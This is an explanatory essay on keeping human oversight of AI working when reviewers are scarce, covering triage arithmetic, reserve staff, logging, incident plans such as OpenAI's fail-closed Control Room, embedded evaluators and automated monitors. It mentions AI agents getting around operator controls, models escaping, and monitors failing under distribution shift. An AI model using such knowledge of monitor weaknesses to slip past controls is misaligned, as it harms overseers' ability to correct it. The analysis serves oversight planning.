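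The minimum should be a share of errors caught rather than a share of cases reviewed, which is too easy to meet because an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can review them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI agents producing more than people can follow. Automation bias and fatigue lead reviewers to approve outputs by reflex, and reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need, long before anything visibly fails. Managers can test for this by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Beck and colleagues did with their emissions figures.

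Trained reserve staff are harder to arrange because training can take years. A new FDA investigator, for example, needs two to three years before inspecting a foreign factory alone. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The people named in the plan have to be available, be able to do the work without the AI, and stay in practice.

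A reserve is worth having even if it can't cover the whole shortfall. The review team in the worked example built up a backlog of 258,000 cases in 60 days and needed another 258 days to clear it. Suppose it had a reserve able to do 1,600 reviews a day, a fifth of the team's normal capacity, and everyone in the reserve could work through the emergency. The backlog would reach 162,000 cases. Clearing it would take 162 days if the reserve left on day 61, but 62 days if the reserve stayed until the backlog was gone. Most agencies would be tempted to send the extra people home as soon as the emergency was over, and would lose about half of the time the reserve could have saved.

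Some agencies already employ people who could serve as a reserve. The FDA could ask the 64 or so drug investigators who moved to other jobs inside the agency to keep up their training and return to investigative work in an emergency, though many of them left that work to get away from the travel.

Logs allow an auditor to check later what nobody could check at the time. They should record each input and output, the model version, the reviewer's decision, the time the reviewer spent and any bypassed warnings. A copy must be kept where neither an attacker nor the operator can reach it, and the recording must run without staff, as the IAEA's cameras did in 2020. An overseer returning after an emergency can then work through the backlog, whereas if the logs are incomplete, some of what happened can never be checked. Even complete logs don't help the people harmed by errors in the meantime.

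Funding has to continue when the yearly budget lapses, and it has to cover more than salaries. When CISA's staff returned in April 2026, the agency could pay for little else. Chatham House asks politicians to make AI safety institutes financially sustainable, and a legislature could do this by funding the essential functions several years ahead. Legislatures also use yearly budgets to oversee agencies, but they would keep most of that influence if they protected only the functions on the list.

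If somebody relaxes a safety rule in an emergency, the rule should take effect again automatically on a fixed date unless a different person reviews the case and extends the relaxation. If the reviewers are still away on that date, the system could keep running at the minimum oversight level, handling fewer cases if necessary. Chatham House recommends similar limits on governments' emergency powers: triggers that legislators define beforehand, boundaries that courts set, and strict transparency.

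An overseer should also publish its findings by a set date unless a named official gives written reasons for holding them back. If some details are dangerous, it should normally withhold only those. Under this rule, whoever paused the American testing centre's public reports would have had to sign a public explanation and renew it.

### Three rules for a day with too few reviewers

Even a well-prepared team may receive more cases than it can review. On one day of the emergency in the worked example, the team receives 9,100 cases and has enough staff to review 4,800. Suppose 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, which makes 455 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the cases they see.

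If the team picks cases at random, the 4,800 it reviews contain about 240 errors. It catches 216 of them and misses 239 of the day's 455. It does better with software that ranks cases by risk, provided the ranking is good. If the riskiest 4,800 cases contain 80% of the errors, only 127 get through:

errors left = all errors × (1 − share of errors in the reviewed cases × share of those caught)

455 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) = 127

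The team could also cap the system at 4,800 cases a day and review every one. Only 24 errors would then get through, but 4,300 cases would get no output.

| Rule | Errors left if the ranking works | Errors left if the ranking is useless | Cases unserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at random | 239 | 239 | 0 |
| Review the riskiest first | 127 | 239 | 0 |
| Cap use at 4,800 | 24 | 24 | 4,300 |

The ranking also comes from a model, so distribution shift can ruin it. If it becomes no better than chance, the top 4,800 cases hold 53% of the errors, the same share as a random 4,800, and the team misses 239 again. If the emergency produces errors mainly in cases that used to be safe, the ranking can do worse than chance. The top 4,800 might then hold only 40% of the errors, and 291 would get through.

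When the ranking fails, reviewers find 216 errors a day instead of 328, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the AI. The team can guard against this mistake by using 300 of its reviews to check a random sample of the cases it would otherwise skip. After three days, reviewers will have found about 17 errors in that sample if the ranking works and about 40 if it is useless. While the ranking works, reviewers will miss at most about 15 more errors a day because of the sample, since those 300 reviews would have gone to somewhat riskier cases.

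Whether to cap use depends on what happens to the people who get no output. Compared with reviewing the riskiest cases first, the cap prevents 103 errors and leaves 4,300 cases unserved, or about 42 for each error prevented. The cap is worthwhile only if one wrong output does more harm than leaving 42 people without the system. If the risk ranking is useless, that number drops to 20. The decision was easy for Michigan's fraud findings, because a claimant who got no output was not accused, but it would be much harder for an ambulance service.

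A minimum oversight level can produce a result between these extremes. Suppose managers decided before the emergency, when they had time to debate it, that the team must catch at least 60% of errors. Reviewing the riskiest cases first catches 72%, so the system can keep running at full volume. If the ranking fails, the team catches only 47% at that volume. To get back to 60%, it has to cut intake to 7,200 cases, of which it can review two thirds. That leaves 1,900 cases unserved instead of 4,300, and the team misses 144 errors.

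If the number of cases is limited, somebody still has to decide which ones to turn away. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that having an AI choose by judging content brings back the errors the limit was meant to contain, while having people choose uses up the time it was meant to save. Choosing by order of arrival or by lottery avoids both problems but treats urgent and trivial cases alike.

AI can also cause the surge in cases. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that review becomes nominal once cases keep arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, which can happen without any other emergency.

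### Plans for an AI system that goes wrong

Most existing plans are for emergencies that the AI causes while its overseers can work normally. They are still useful, but less so, when the emergency disrupts the overseers themselves.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), one of the earlier plans, lists five kinds of restriction that companies can combine when they run models on their own servers: blocking some users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. These restrictions don't work for models that anyone can download. In one of the paper's scenarios, users turn a model into agents that run a political destabilisation campaign. The developer limits the number of prompts per hour for almost everyone but exempts customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services. The same hourly limit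 could also cap use when a team is short of reviewers.

Three years later, the set of tools was still incomplete. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures to slow down, suspend or end access to deployed models, and found four vendors that offered them in part.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around the operator's controls. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include running drills, testing and securing the monitors that watch the agents, keeping evidence, being able to shut an agent down quickly, notifying the government and sharing information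 publicly.

Several of these practices, especially the drills and the evidence, would also help a weakened overseer. Notifying the government is less dependable, because CISA might take some time to answer a company that reported an incident during another funding lapse.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Guidelines for generative AI followed in September 2025, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase, such as suspending access to critically dangerous models during the response and rehearsing past incidents afterwards. Their main interest is prevention,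 which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Keeping a regulator working when its own staff can't come to work is a different problem.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to Ifeng's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring software sends the system the number of the task to stop, and that task's next request to the model for output is refused. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the models are not permitted to run until it is working again.

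Engineers call this failing closed, and it amounts to a minimum level of oversight that no manager has to enforce. MiDAS, by contrast, kept issuing accusations when nobody was checking them. But Control Room covers research, where an unnecessary halt wastes some of OpenAI's time and computing. OpenAI handles its public services separately. A hospital could not accept a tool that shut down whenever its monitoring did, unless the hospital had another way to care for its patients.

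### Plans that also test the overseer

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a government would need to be able to do, because nobody can predict which AI crisis will come. For example, Britain put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020 and then faced COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues therefore collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, such as a model that escapes or an AI-assisted cyberattack. They define each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". For each scenario, they ask whether the government would need that capability, whether it could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

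In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and they treat the results as tentative. All but one of the 13 would need preparation. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at the same time, so a government with most of them might still fail. Coordination ranked first under most ways of setting priorities. That suggests naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist, both of which cost almost nothing.

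The method assumes a generally competent government, and actual capacity would need a separate audit. One way to combine the two would be to ask in every scenario whether the emergency also disables the overseer. An AI-assisted cyberattack during a funding lapse would then be a separate scenario, and a capability that works only when CISA is fully staffed would fail it.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm from a strike should trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the system's part in the strike. A House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports targeting, but it wouldn't require a pause. The Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts emerge about its reliability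 or lawfulness.

Hudson's stop rule would change the incentives after a strike like the one on Minab. The Pentagon now loses little by delaying its findings. Under the rule, delay would keep a tool that commanders value out of use, so they would want the review finished. They would also have a stronger motive to dispute the evidence, so someone outside the command would need to decide whether it is credible. If the fault lay in the old target database, suspending the AI alone would not prevent the same mistake from happening again.

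Evaluators who work inside AI companies could keep their access when outside channels fail, as the OCC's examiners did when banks stopped sending files. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months.

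Apollo's terms are fairly close to publication by default. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

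Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and is too close to the company socially, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The power to revoke access matters most in an emergency, when a company may want fewer outsiders present. Bank examiners have a legal right to stay, but an AI evaluator would at least need a contract that guarantees access during an incident and names replacements for anyone who falls ill.

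The table shows how far each plan covers the two kinds of failure.

| Plan or practice | If the AI fails | If the overseer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting or withdrawing models | Limits or stops the harm | A cap on use helps a team short of reviewers |
| US agencies' guidance | Detection, shutdown and evidence | Drills and evidence help, but someone must receive the notices |
| Chinese emergency planning | Four phases, from prevention to recovery | Rehearsals help |
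| OpenAI's Control Room | Halts research models in seconds | Models stop if the halt system fails |
| Capability-based planning | Shows what a government must be able to do | Assumes a competent government |
| Civilian stop rule | Suspends the system | Makes delay costly for those investigating themselves |
| Embedded evaluators | May find failures early | Keep access, unless the company revokes it |

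### What spare capacity costs

The obvious objection to a reserve is the expense. If a serious emergency comes once in ten years and lasts a few months, reviewers hired only for emergencies would be idle more than 95% of the time, and few legislatures would pay for them.

A part-time reserve takes far less working time. Suppose its members have other jobs and spend ten of their 250 working days a year on training and practice reviews. A reserve a fifth the size of the main team would then use about 0.8% as much working time as that team (20% × 4%). Ten days a year might be enough for someone who sorts social media posts or benefit claims, but is unlikely to be enough for a drug investigator who hasn't done the job before. The members' usual employers would also have to manage without them during the emergency.

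Written plans cost even less. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks developing frameworks and playbooks for AI incidents third for cost-effectiveness. Companies also accept large overheads when they take a risk seriously. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

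An organisation can still decide against a reserve, but it then has to accept more errors or serve fewer people in an emergency, and it should say beforehand which it has chosen.

### When withdrawing the AI does harm

Overseers may need to switch off an AI system in a crisis, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown may cause deaths in some industries. The danger grows as more organisations come to depend on a model. They recommend that developers and customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

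This is a strong argument against automatic shutdowns but a weaker one against a minimum oversight level, which can reduce use gradually. If the ambulance service has a paper-based way of ranking calls, the 1,900 callers above the limit get a slower or cruder ranking but still get an ambulance. If the staff who knew the paper method left years ago, those callers may get nothing useful. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls such a fallback fictional and recommends that firms exercise their fallbacks to find out whether they work. Systems that can't have a fallback should get reserve reviewers first.

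Organisations also need to keep a record when they withdraw an AI system. *AI Debris* (2026) treats withdrawal as a formal process in which the organisation preserves the system's past decisions, reviews what went wrong and makes somebody responsible for the remaining risks. It also warns that without some legal protection for those who report failures, only organisations with little to hide will adopt the process.

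### Whether automated monitors could do the job

Automated monitors keep working when staff are ill or sent home for lack of funding, and they can check every case. A monitor that catches 70% of the errors in 9,100 cases would miss 137, while a short-handed team reviewing 4,800 of those cases at random would miss 239. If distribution shift cut the monitor's detection rate to 30%, however, it would miss 319, more than the team.

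Using both is better than using either alone. If people also review their random 4,800, and miss different errors than the monitor does, 72 errors remain in normal conditions and 167 after the shift. The human reviews also show that the monitor has deteriorated, which its own alerts would not. But a monitor that learned from the same data as the AI it checks will tend to miss that AI's errors, so the real gain could be much smaller. False alarms reduce the gain further, because a person has to look at each one.

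Monitors can make up for many missing reviewers, as long as some people remain to test the monitors. They can't supply the authority to act on a warning. The commanders with the power to stop the Minab strike reportedly bypassed the software's warnings.
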